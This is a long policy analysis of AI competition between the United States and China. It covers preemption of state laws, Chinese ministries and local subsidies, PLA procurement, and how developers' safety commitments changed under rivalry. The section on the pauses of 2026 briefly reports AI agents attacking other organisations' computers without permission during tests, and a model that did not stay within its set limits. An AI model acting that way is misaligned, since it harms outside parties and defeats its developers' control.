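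Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing them, and 40 state attorneys general from both parties objected. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. In the order, he justified this partly by citing a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. A president cannot repeal state laws, so he needs Congress or the courts to override them.

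A national law could replace the state rules with stronger ones. Companies would spend less complying with one set of rules than with 50, and the law would reach developers in every state. If Congress overrode the state rules without replacing them, it would remove the only binding duties in the United States written specifically for frontier developers. Much of the argument about federal override is about which of the two Congress would pass.

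### The China argument in lobbying

American technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation before the current AI race. At a Senate hearing in April 2018, a photographer captured the notes of Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg. The notes showed that if senators raised breaking up the company, he planned to answer that a break-up would strengthen Chinese firms.

AI companies have made the same kind of argument about specific rules:

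- In January 2025 Nvidia attacked a Biden administration rule limiting chip exports to most countries, saying it would weaken American competitiveness.
- In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from hundreds of proposed state AI bills, and warned that China could benefit from a tangle of state rules.
- In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began a campaign against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. It said laws like his would help China win.

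OpenAI's position changed between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that a federal agency should license powerful models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead.

The 2026 order is the best-documented case in which the argument about China may have shortened a safety step. Trump gave the lead over China as his reason for postponing the order, and the review then shrank from 90 days to 30. Sacks praised the change because companies could run the review alongside their other preparations without delaying a release. "In the AI race, every day counts," he wrote, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). But tech companies were also pressing for changes, and they had commercial reasons to avoid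 a delay. Nobody outside the White House can tell whether Trump would have agreed to them without the argument about China.

A company can profit from citing the rivalry with China and still be right that it is real. Supporters of stricter rules cite it too, including the 17 former officials and Anthropic, which uses it to argue for chip controls that would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia cites China to argue against similar controls. Since the same rivalry can be used to justify opposite policies, it doesn't by itself show which policy is right.

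One way to judge the argument is to estimate how much a rule would shorten the American lead. If a 30-day review causes no delay, as Sacks suggested, a 90-day review would delay each release by up to 60 days, or between a fifth and a third of the American lead of six to nine months in public models. The loss would not grow with every release, because developers could work on the next model during the review, and Chinese developers who learn from American releases would also have to wait longer. A 60-day delay would be a much smaller loss than losing the race, which opponents often say such rules would mean, though a government could still decide that 60 days was too much.

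The same estimate for California's law is close to zero, since companies can publish plans and report incidents without holding anything back. Fifty conflicting state laws would cost more, mostly in lawyers' time. Companies therefore have a better case against conflicting laws than against any single law passed so far.

### When the president decides

Federal agencies responded to Trump's order against Anthropic almost uniformly over a weekend, including the departments that had been unable to agree about Megaspeed for a year. The agency that buys software for the rest of the government and the government's personnel office both suspended Claude the same day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it on the Saturday, and Bessent announced on the Monday that Treasury was ending all use of Anthropic's products. An internal State Department instruction gave "POTUS", the president,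 as the reason.

The unity did not last either. By mid-April senior White House officials were discussing Mythos with Amodei, and the NSA and NASA had reportedly begun using it. Trump had not needed to persuade any agency that Claude was dangerous, and the earlier order did not keep agencies from using Mythos for long once they wanted it.

Krasner's objection to Allison applies here, since much of the division in Washington exists because the president permits it. Trump could have told Lutnick to list Megaspeed at any point. Instead he said he understood both sides, and the matter stayed with Commerce until the press reported on it. He stepped in over the review of frontier models, and the order followed his wishes within two weeks. Treating the executive branch as a single actor therefore works fairly well when the president makes a decision himself, but badly when he leaves it to others.

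Even an attentive president controls only part of what the country does about AI. Trump could not get the ban on state AI laws through a Senate his own party controlled, and Judge Lin struck down much of what he and Hegseth had done to Anthropic. Companies decide how fast to build unless someone has the legal authority to stop them.

The cases are also a biased sample. They became public because the people involved were angry enough to sue or talk to reporters, and leaks usually favor one side. When agencies agree about AI, there is much less public evidence of it. The federal government may therefore be more united on most AI decisions than these disputes suggest, including on staying ahead of China, which none of the officials involved opposed.

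## Who wants what in China: ministries, party bodies and local governments

Scholars have argued since the 1980s that the Chinese government is much less united than it looks from abroad. Ministers rarely criticize one another in public, so outsiders have to look at the rules, spending and purchases of each part of the state to infer what it wants.

### How officials bargain over orders from the top

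This idea is usually called fragmented authoritarianism. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg introduced it in 1988, according to Brødsgaard's *"Fragmented Authoritarianism" or "Integrated Fragmentation"?*. A few top party leaders can decide almost anything. Below them, many bodies share authority, and most cannot give one another orders. For example, a ministry and a province have the same rank, so a minister cannot command a provincial governor. A city's industry bureau answers to both the province's industry department and the city's mayor.

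Lieberthal and Oksenberg studied energy projects, including the Three Gorges Dam. The water ministry promoted the dam, the ministry in charge of shipping worried about navigation, and Sichuan province stood to lose land to the reservoir. The ministries and the province argued about the dam for decades.

*Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992) explains why bargaining became more common after the economic reforms of the late 1970s. Local governments began to collect and spend money outside the central budget, which made them less sensitive to Beijing's demands. Leaders punished officials less often for backing an idea that lost, so officials argued harder for their own projects. Beijing also began to require feasibility studies, which agencies used to gather support for what they already wanted to do.

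Bargaining in this sense is a negotiation over resources between units that can block each other. An order from Beijing may therefore change as it is passed down, because each body asks for money or an exemption in return for its help. The idea is much like Allison's account of bargaining in Washington, and Lieberthal acknowledges the influence. Neither man thinks leaders are helpless.

The evidence came mainly from economic agencies, where foreign scholars could interview officials up to the rank of vice-minister. Hardly anyone had similar access to the security services, and Lieberthal calls the army "virtually a separate state". The theory is therefore more reliable for decisions about data centres and subsidies than for decisions about military AI.

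### What Xi Jinping has changed

Since becoming party leader in November 2012, Xi Jinping has moved power from ministries and provinces to the party's central bodies. Lim Jaehwan's *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (Japan Forum on International Relations, 2021) examines how much difference this has made. Its test case is military-civil fusion, a policy that encourages the army and civilian companies to share technology and markets.

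Xi's predecessor had failed to create a body that could coordinate the government and the army on this policy. Xi created a commission to do so in January 2017 and chaired it himself, and the provinces set up their own versions. But about a dozen state conglomerates still controlled the weapons business from research to procurement. The army, the planning commission and the agency that manages state-owned companies did not seem to agree on what to do about them. The Japan Forum on International Relations essay concludes that it was too early to say whether Xi's commission had overcome the old divisions. It adds that Beijing may have left local governments some freedom on purpose, to benefit from their ideas.

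Monique Taylor and Jeremy Garlick think "fragmentation" is now the wrong word, at least for foreign policy. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation*, they describe a "flexible" system in which leaders set the goals and officials and companies choose how to pursue them, within limits that everyone understands. Those who overstep lose their positions. For example, a state-owned company replaced CEFC, a private company that was supposed to promote Chinese interests in the Czech Republic, after CEFC failed to deliver promised investments and its senior figures faced corruption accusations.

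Taylor and Garlick also suggest that China often behaves inconsistently on purpose, to confuse its rivals. This makes their theory hard to test, because both consistent and inconsistent behaviour could support it.

If Beijing wanted to slow its own companies and cities in an AI race, it could probably stop one company or one model within days. Persuading 31 provincial governments to stop promoting the same industry is harder, as Beijing has found with solar panels and electric cars.

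### What each body is rewarded for

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes which Chinese bodies deal with AI, and the middle column of the table is based on it. The last column is inferred from each body's duties, because China does not publish how it judges its ministers.

| Body | Main duties in AI | What probably counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)** | Online content, algorithms and data | No politically embarrassing answers from chatbots |
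| **Ministry of Industry and Information Technology** | Industrial policy and technical standards | More production and wider use of AI in industry |
| **National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC)** | Economic planning, investment and infrastructure | Growth without too much wasted building |
| **Ministry of Science and Technology** | Research funding and innovation | Scientific breakthroughs |
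| **Ministry of Foreign Affairs** | International AI governance | Foreign support for Chinese proposals |
| **Ministry of Public Security** | Cybercrime and network protection | Public order and few successful attacks |
| **Ministry of State Security** | Intelligence and threats to the state | Early warning of foreign and domestic threats |
| **People's Liberation Army (PLA)** | Military uses and military risk | Systems that work in battle and obey orders |

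Different leaders supervise these bodies. In mid-2026, Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, had influence over the CAC through a party commission. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversaw planning and science, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversaw industry. The army has its own chain of command, which also ends with Xi. A dispute between the CAC and the industry ministry could therefore reach Xi before anyone had the authority to settle it. Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design", because Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders who can check one another.

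The CAC has the most direct control over what the public can use. Companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public must file them with the CAC, and developers of large models need a security assessment. The agency had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The US government has no comparable legal power over the release of models.

But the CAC exists largely to control information. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. A model that refuses to discuss Chinese politics could pass the CAC's checks and still help someone attack a power grid. Asia Society finds no Chinese body that both specialises in frontier-model risks and has authority across all the areas those risks affect. Some research institutes are learning to test for these risks, but they cannot order a company to do anything.

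Other bodies have less power than their duties suggest. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but lacks the rank and budget to direct domestic ministries. The National Data Administration, which the government created in 2023 under the NDRC, is supposed to get large technology companies to share their data, but companies reportedly resisted when it tried to find out what data they had.

The NDRC has been gaining influence. It has intervened when AI companies tried to restructure overseas, and it can step into sensitive cases that the commerce ministry is handling. But its AI work concerns data centres and industry rather than the safety of frontier models. If it becomes the leading agency on AI, growth and self-sufficiency will probably get more attention than they would under the CAC.

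### A rule that seven agencies signed

On 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, the CAC alone issued draft rules for generative AI. Six other agencies, including the NDRC and the ministries of industry, science and public security, also signed the final version, which came out in July. The table compares some of the provisions.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
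|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make it more accurate |
| **Users' identity** | Providers must check users' real identities | Requirement removed |
| **User profiles** | Limits on building profiles of users | Limits removed |
| **Repeated errors** | Providers must retrain the model within three months | No fixed deadline |
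| **Fines** | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | No amount given, though penalties under other laws still apply |
| **Models not offered to the public** | No clear exemption | Exempt |

Cooley's *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* notes the changes to the rules on identity and profiling, and Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* notes the change on fines. The new wording about accuracy may have mattered most to developers, since no language model could have met the original standard.

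The additions also favoured development. The final text gives "equal importance to development and security" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *China Issues Generative AI Regulations*, 2023) and cites China's law on scientific and technological progress as part of its legal basis. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) links this to the arrival of other ministries that wanted a say in regulating AI. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise finds the CAC less prominent in the final version.

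As fragmented authoritarianism would predict, an agency responsible for controlling content wrote a strict draft, and agencies responsible for growth and research helped to loosen it. But nobody outside the government has seen what the ministries said to one another, and other explanations are plausible. Companies and experts sent in comments, and the lawyers Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) attribute the revisions to public feedback. Senior leaders may also have ordered the relaxation. On 28 April, 17 days after the draft appeared, the Politburo (about two dozen senior party leaders) called for more attention to general AI and an environment that encouraged innovation, though it also mentioned preventing risks.

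These explanations are compatible. Ministries that disliked the draft could have used the companies' complaints to support their case, and the Politburo's statement would have made it hard for the CAC to refuse. None of them depends on competition from abroad, though ChatGPT's success probably made the leadership less willing to hold Chinese developers back.

The 2023 rules let a Chinese company build and use a very powerful system in-house without filing it with the CAC. This exemption matters more now than it did in 2023. The rules were never meant to prevent a loss of control, so relaxing them is better evidence of who influences AI policy than of how seriously China takes extreme risks.

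A broader AI law has also made slow progress. Morrison Foerster's *China* reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, planned in 2023 to prepare a draft. By 2025 the draft was no longer in the council's annual legislative plan. China amended its Cybersecurity Law that year to mention AI safety, which was quicker than getting every ministry to agree on a new law.

### Why cities pay for AI

Party officials one level up decide whether a mayor or governor is promoted. Economists long thought that economic growth was the surest way to earn promotion. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, studied provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that those whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their jobs.

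*Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) disputes the claim that officials are promoted for economic growth. It examined who gained rank at party congresses and found that connections to senior leaders, education and the ability to collect revenue helped, but found no evidence that growth did. In 2013 the party also told its personnel officials to stop judging local leaders by growth figures alone.

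A mayor has reasons to spend money on AI under both accounts. If growth matters, a data centre adds to investment immediately, even if nobody uses it later. If loyalty matters, supporting an industry that Xi has praised visibly shows it. Many cities also need new sources of revenue, because a property slump has reduced their income from land sales.

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Chinese government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Local governments control many of these funds. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) in vouchers for AI companies, including 600 million yuan to help them rent computing power. Later that year the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used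 Chinese chips, which need more power than Nvidia's to do the same work.

Local governments and investors then built too many data centers. *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom*, published by MIT Technology Review in March 2025, reported that developers had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024. At least 150 were running by the end of 2024. Chinese news outlets estimated that up to 80 per cent of the new computing capacity was idle. Some builders had little experience of AI, and some chose remote places with cheap power but slow connections to customers. Many had expected companies to rent chips for training new models, but demand was moving towards running existing ones.

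#### What Beijing did about it

The NDRC reviewed the industry in early 2025 and barred local governments from taking part in small data-centre projects, according to a Reuters investigation that July. Reuters also found more than 100 cancelled projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. The industry ministry was working with state telecoms companies on a national network to sell spare capacity.

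At a conference on cities in July 2025, Xi questioned whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The next month, Zhang Kailin, an NDRC official, promised to prevent disorderly competition in AI and encouraged provinces to build on their own strengths. But the central government did not tell provinces to stop, and that same month the State Council told the whole country to use more AI.

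Much of China's glut of data centres came from mayors copying one another. An American analyst who added up the announced projects could wrongly conclude that Beijing was preparing to race towards superintelligence. Developers also need one large cluster to train a frontier model, and small clusters of mixed chips spread across many cities are a poor substitute.

DeepSeek, the developer that did most to change American opinion about Chinese AI, got its funding from a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, rather than from this spending. Local subsidies do help other companies, and idle chips could become useful if demand grows, but both are weak evidence of a national plan to win a race.

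### What the army fears and what it buys

PLA writers expect AI to transform war, and some worry that officers might not keep up. Elsa Kania describes their debate in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). Some Chinese strategists use the title phrase for a point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to follow. A commander would then have to let machines make more of the decisions or risk losing to an enemy who did.

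*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, reviews dozens of Chinese-language articles on military AI. The articles' writers complained about poor data, weak networks and inadequate testing. They also feared that an enemy could deceive or hack AI systems, and that officers could not trust machines whose reasoning they did not understand. Some warned that such systems could escalate a conflict.

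The PLA also has a political reason for caution. It belongs to the Communist Party rather than to the state, and its first principle is absolute obedience to the party. A weapon that acted on its own could violate that principle as badly as a disloyal general. But Kania points out that automation may also appeal to senior officers who doubt their junior staff's skills.

These articles are a limited guide to what the PLA will do. Military journals publish what censors allow, and an officer who stresses a weakness may be asking for money to fix it. Complaints about inadequate testing can lead to more testing or to faster buying.

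*Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 CSET study, examined procurement notices for 343 AI equipment contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on such equipment. The PLA was buying autonomous vehicles, tools for analysing intelligence, and software that predicts when equipment will need repair. A later CSET study found 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Most of the organisations that won at least two were companies that reported no state ownership.

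Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, thinks Americans exaggerate the military side of Chinese AI. He writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the companies behind China's most advanced models are all civilian, with few or no links to the army. He also criticises CSET for encouraging the view that the United States could slow China by controlling key technologies.

Triolo may be right about the companies' aims, but the army can use their models without their cooperation, because DeepSeek and several competitors let anyone download them. In October 2025 Reuters reported on about a dozen army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. Since 2018 the army has also run teams in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen that look for commercial advances with military uses. According to Asia Society, the teams seem to have kept working during recent purges of senior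 officers.

These purchases are consistent with an army that wants many narrow tools quickly, and none amounts to a military programme to build superintelligence. They raise the risk of hasty military use more than the risk that a frontier system will escape control. Secret contracts could differ, since the most sensitive work is least likely to appear in public notices.

### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

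Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, believes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him and add that groups with a stake in competitive policies have also exaggerated foreign threats before.

Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and thought current methods were probably not enough to reach it. Chinese leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a programme like the Manhattan Project. The leaders wanted AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the real race is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

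Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies spread the story of an AI race through advertisements, policy papers and congressional hearings. Its author works with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support for his view. Their research is more persuasive about how the story spread in Washington than about what Chinese leaders intend.

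#### The emphasis on adoption

Chinese policy documents mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI development should be self-reliant and focused on applications. The State Council's "AI+" plan, published that August, sets targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents in key areas by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, but sets no date for AGI.

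Beijing's attitude to American chips also suggests that it is not determined to reach superintelligence as soon as possible. In the summer of 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip to China. The CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, even though many of those companies wanted more Nvidia chips. A government rushing to superintelligence would have let them buy every chip they could get. Beijing seems to have cared more about building up its own chip industry, though that could also be preparation for a longer race.

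#### Evidence of a race

Some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI or something beyond it. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said AGI is his company's goal. In February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's main aim in AI, and Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. That September Wu described AGI as a step toward superintelligence.

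The state is spending heavily too. In early 2025 it set up a 60 billion yuan AI investment fund, and the state-owned Bank of China promised the industry 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years. Analysts at Bank of America estimated that China would invest 600 to 700 billion yuan (up to $98 billion) in AI in 2025, including about 400 billion yuan from the government. Officials also reportedly told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests they regard the researchers' knowledge as a national asset.

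Most of this money would be useful for ordinary AI products as well. Translators who always write "AGI" can make official plans sound more ambitious than they are, because the Chinese phrase for AGI can mean any general-purpose AI, including today's chatbots. When the city of Beijing published measures to promote it in 2023, many of them concerned computing power, data and practical uses.

A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that the race has a clear finish line but describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit". It expects them to be well placed to follow if American companies reach superintelligence. A country can therefore keep up the pressure on its rivals without trying to come first, because American developers will worry about a competitor a few months behind them whatever that competitor's government has planned.

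#### Different answers for different actors

It is hard to say what China wants from AI, partly because China is not a single actor. Some Chinese founders are trying to build AGI and adjust their plans to what American companies release. Ministries compete with the United States over chips, standards and the use of AI in industry. Local governments compete mainly with one another. Public evidence suggests that the national leadership wants China to be strong in AI and independent of American suppliers, but has not committed the country to reaching superintelligence first.

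In the basic race model, American developers can take more precautions if Chinese leaders do not much fear reaching superintelligence second. But a Chinese founder who badly wants to win may fear it more than they do, and the 2023 rules on generative AI let him develop a model in-house without the CAC's approval.

The leaders could also change their minds. Triolo wrote in 2025 that officials in Beijing knew the American argument that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage, but had probably not thought through its implications. He warned that if they came to believe it, they might act against Taiwan, where American companies have their most advanced chips made. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's evidence also dates from 2025, and advisers who doubted then that AGI was close have since seen AI systems improve considerably.

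#### What open sources cannot show

The Politburo does not publish its debates, and China's published military budget does not show what the army spends on AI. Public plans may leave out the most sensitive goals. The lack of a visible Manhattan Project for AI in China is only modest evidence against a secret one. The original employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most members of Congress did not know what it was for.

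The emphasis on adoption may also reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of ambition. A government that wanted to race but lacked enough computing power might publish much the same plans. If Chinese factories could make advanced chips in large numbers, Beijing's choices would reveal more about its aims. It would have to either keep spreading chips among companies and cities or concentrate them in one project. It could keep a decision to concentrate them secret for a while, but it would have trouble hiding the power lines and cooling equipment that hundreds of thousands of chips in one place would need.

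## What developers and governments have done with safety work under competition

Developers publish safety policies and some of their test results, governments publish budgets, and staff sometimes tell reporters when managers cut a test short. These sources can show whether safety work has eroded, for example through fewer tests, less time for testers, weaker promises or lower spending.

All of these signs can mislead. A developer that automates its tests may finish them sooner without missing anything. One that doubles its safety staff may still be less careful than before if its models can now do five times as much damage. A cut in safety work supports the race argument only if rivalry caused it, so the reasons people gave and the rivals they had in mind matter.

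### Less time for testing

The best-known reports of shortened tests concern OpenAI. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. In May 2024, according to the Washington Post, OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in one week. The newspaper's sources complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI presented the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, and the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to announce it before Google's event.

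In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that some testers of OpenAI's newest models were given only days to test them. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, which may explain part of the change. OpenAI's rivals in these accounts are Google, Meta and xAI, all American companies.

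A Chinese rival has also affected OpenAI's timetable. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the competitor and wrote, "we will pull up some releases". He did not mention safety tests. A company can release a finished model sooner without testing it less, but an earlier release date leaves less time for testing unless someone at the company protects that time.

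Outsiders may also be able to see less of what developers do. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index. The transparency index's questions changed between editions, and harder questions may explain some of the fall. Developers also have commercial reasons, largely unrelated to safety, to hide their training data.

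### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised not to add meaningfully to the overall risk and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The clause covers any frontier developer, American or foreign, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced using it.

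The clause makes some sense for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a competitor's model, OpenAI's refusal to give the same help prevents less harm. It makes less sense for loss of control, because a second system that escapes its developer adds to the danger from the first. And if several companies had such clauses, one careless release could allow all of them to relax their safeguards.

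Anthropic went further in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced an earlier promise to pause with promises that depend partly on what competitors do. Under its previous policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic gave a collective action problem as its reason for the change. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

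An appendix to the new policy describes when Anthropic would still hold back. It mainly concerns "highly capable" models, defined by Anthropic as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close** | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
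| **All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can show that they have contained the risk** | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| **A competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In its policy, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is what the race models would predict. The policy also leaves it unclear how a Chinese developer would count. It refers only to "competitors", and a Chinese company several months behind may or may not be one that will "soon develop" an equally capable model.

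In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Politicians had come to favour competitiveness over regulation. And the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, since the RAND Corporation considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

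This change weakened a promise, and competition was one of the stated reasons. It is less clear whether Anthropic also does less safety work. The old pledge had not forced it to stop, because it introduced the safeguards it needed in May 2025. The new policy requires a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and kept the appendix on competitors.

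Anthropic had previously loosened its policy for reasons that did not involve rivals. In October 2024 it extended the maximum gap between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left too little time for more thorough work. In May 2025 it stopped promising to protect its models from theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that such thefts had little effect on the risks in question. Both changes may also have been convenient, but neither is evidence of a race with China.

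### Cuts to military testing

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to cut the staff of its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to about 45 (MIT Technology Review, *The Pentagon is gutting the team that tests AI and weapons systems*, 2025). Congress created the office in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and it also oversees tests of military AI. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated other work and slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year.

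The armed services still test their own systems. But officers who have spent years on a weapon have a reason to pass it, and an independent office with half the staff can check fewer of their claims.

Hegseth justified the cut mainly by citing speed and waste rather than a particular country. The administration was cutting staff across the government that spring, so the office might have shrunk even without rivalry between states. But the Pentagon wants weapons quickly because it expects it may have to fight a war, and its planners regard China as the most demanding opponent. Rivalry probably contributed more to this cut than to OpenAI's launch dates. The main danger from the cut is hasty military use of AI, since the office has no say over how companies build frontier models.

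### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work after AI agents at both companies attacked other organisations' computers without permission during tests.

OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

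In September, after another incident, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it.

These decisions are the best evidence that competition leaves some room for caution. The number of tests a developer runs can be a misleading measure of its caution, since Anthropic ran fewer cyber evaluations for a while because it wanted to be safer. The August pause in training gave up little of the American lead over China, since two weeks is about 5 to 8 per cent of a lead of six to nine months. It could set OpenAI back more against an American company that is roughly level with it.

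But OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped after something had gone wrong, when carrying on could have led to lawsuits, new laws or another attack. A company that stops for those reasons may still do too little to prevent the first accident. The incidents might also have been less likely if the companies had developed their agents more slowly. And because both held back work that August, each had less reason to fear falling behind the other. It is harder to know whether either would have paused for long while the other carried on.

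### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of AI itself, and the summer's incidents had convinced him that a more capable group of misbehaving agents could do enormous damage within six to 12 months. His plan has three steps:

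1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. They would need government help, partly because of competition law.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

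Altman said he agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Anthropic co-founder's plan also includes strict controls on chip exports to China and stronger protection against model theft and distillation.

Amodei expressed a similar view in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, where he worried that if the United States and China were nearly tied in the AI race, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead.

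Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but that American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead. His plan therefore needs a lead of a year or two, and the current lead in public models is shorter. Anthropic has argued that stopping chip smuggling and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would be about long enough. But Amodei also expects agents capable of great damage within a year, so much of that lead might come too late. Until the lead grows to a year or more, a slowdown of that length would need China to slow down as well.

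Widening the lead could also make China less willing to do so. The Associated Press reported that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development completely. He again rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

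In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, is wary of letting Amodei set the terms. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay ahead. This is a good reason to have governments write the rules, but it does not make the proposal wrong. Anthropic also took a risk by inviting outside evaluators in before its rivals were required to do the same.

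Amodei also thinks competition can improve safety, through what he calls a "race to the top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies broadly like Anthropic's within months of its first version in 2023. But this hiring pressure works mainly between companies that compete for the same staff, and few researchers choose between jobs in San Francisco and Beijing.

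### Safety work in China

Chinese researchers are publishing more about frontier safety. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety research group, released the 2026 edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* in July. It found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the subject rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. In the 2024 edition, Concordia had counted nearly 15 such papers a month, on topics such as making models forget dangerous knowledge and testing whether they seek power.

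A researcher can publish a safety paper without any company changing a model. Concordia found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the past year.

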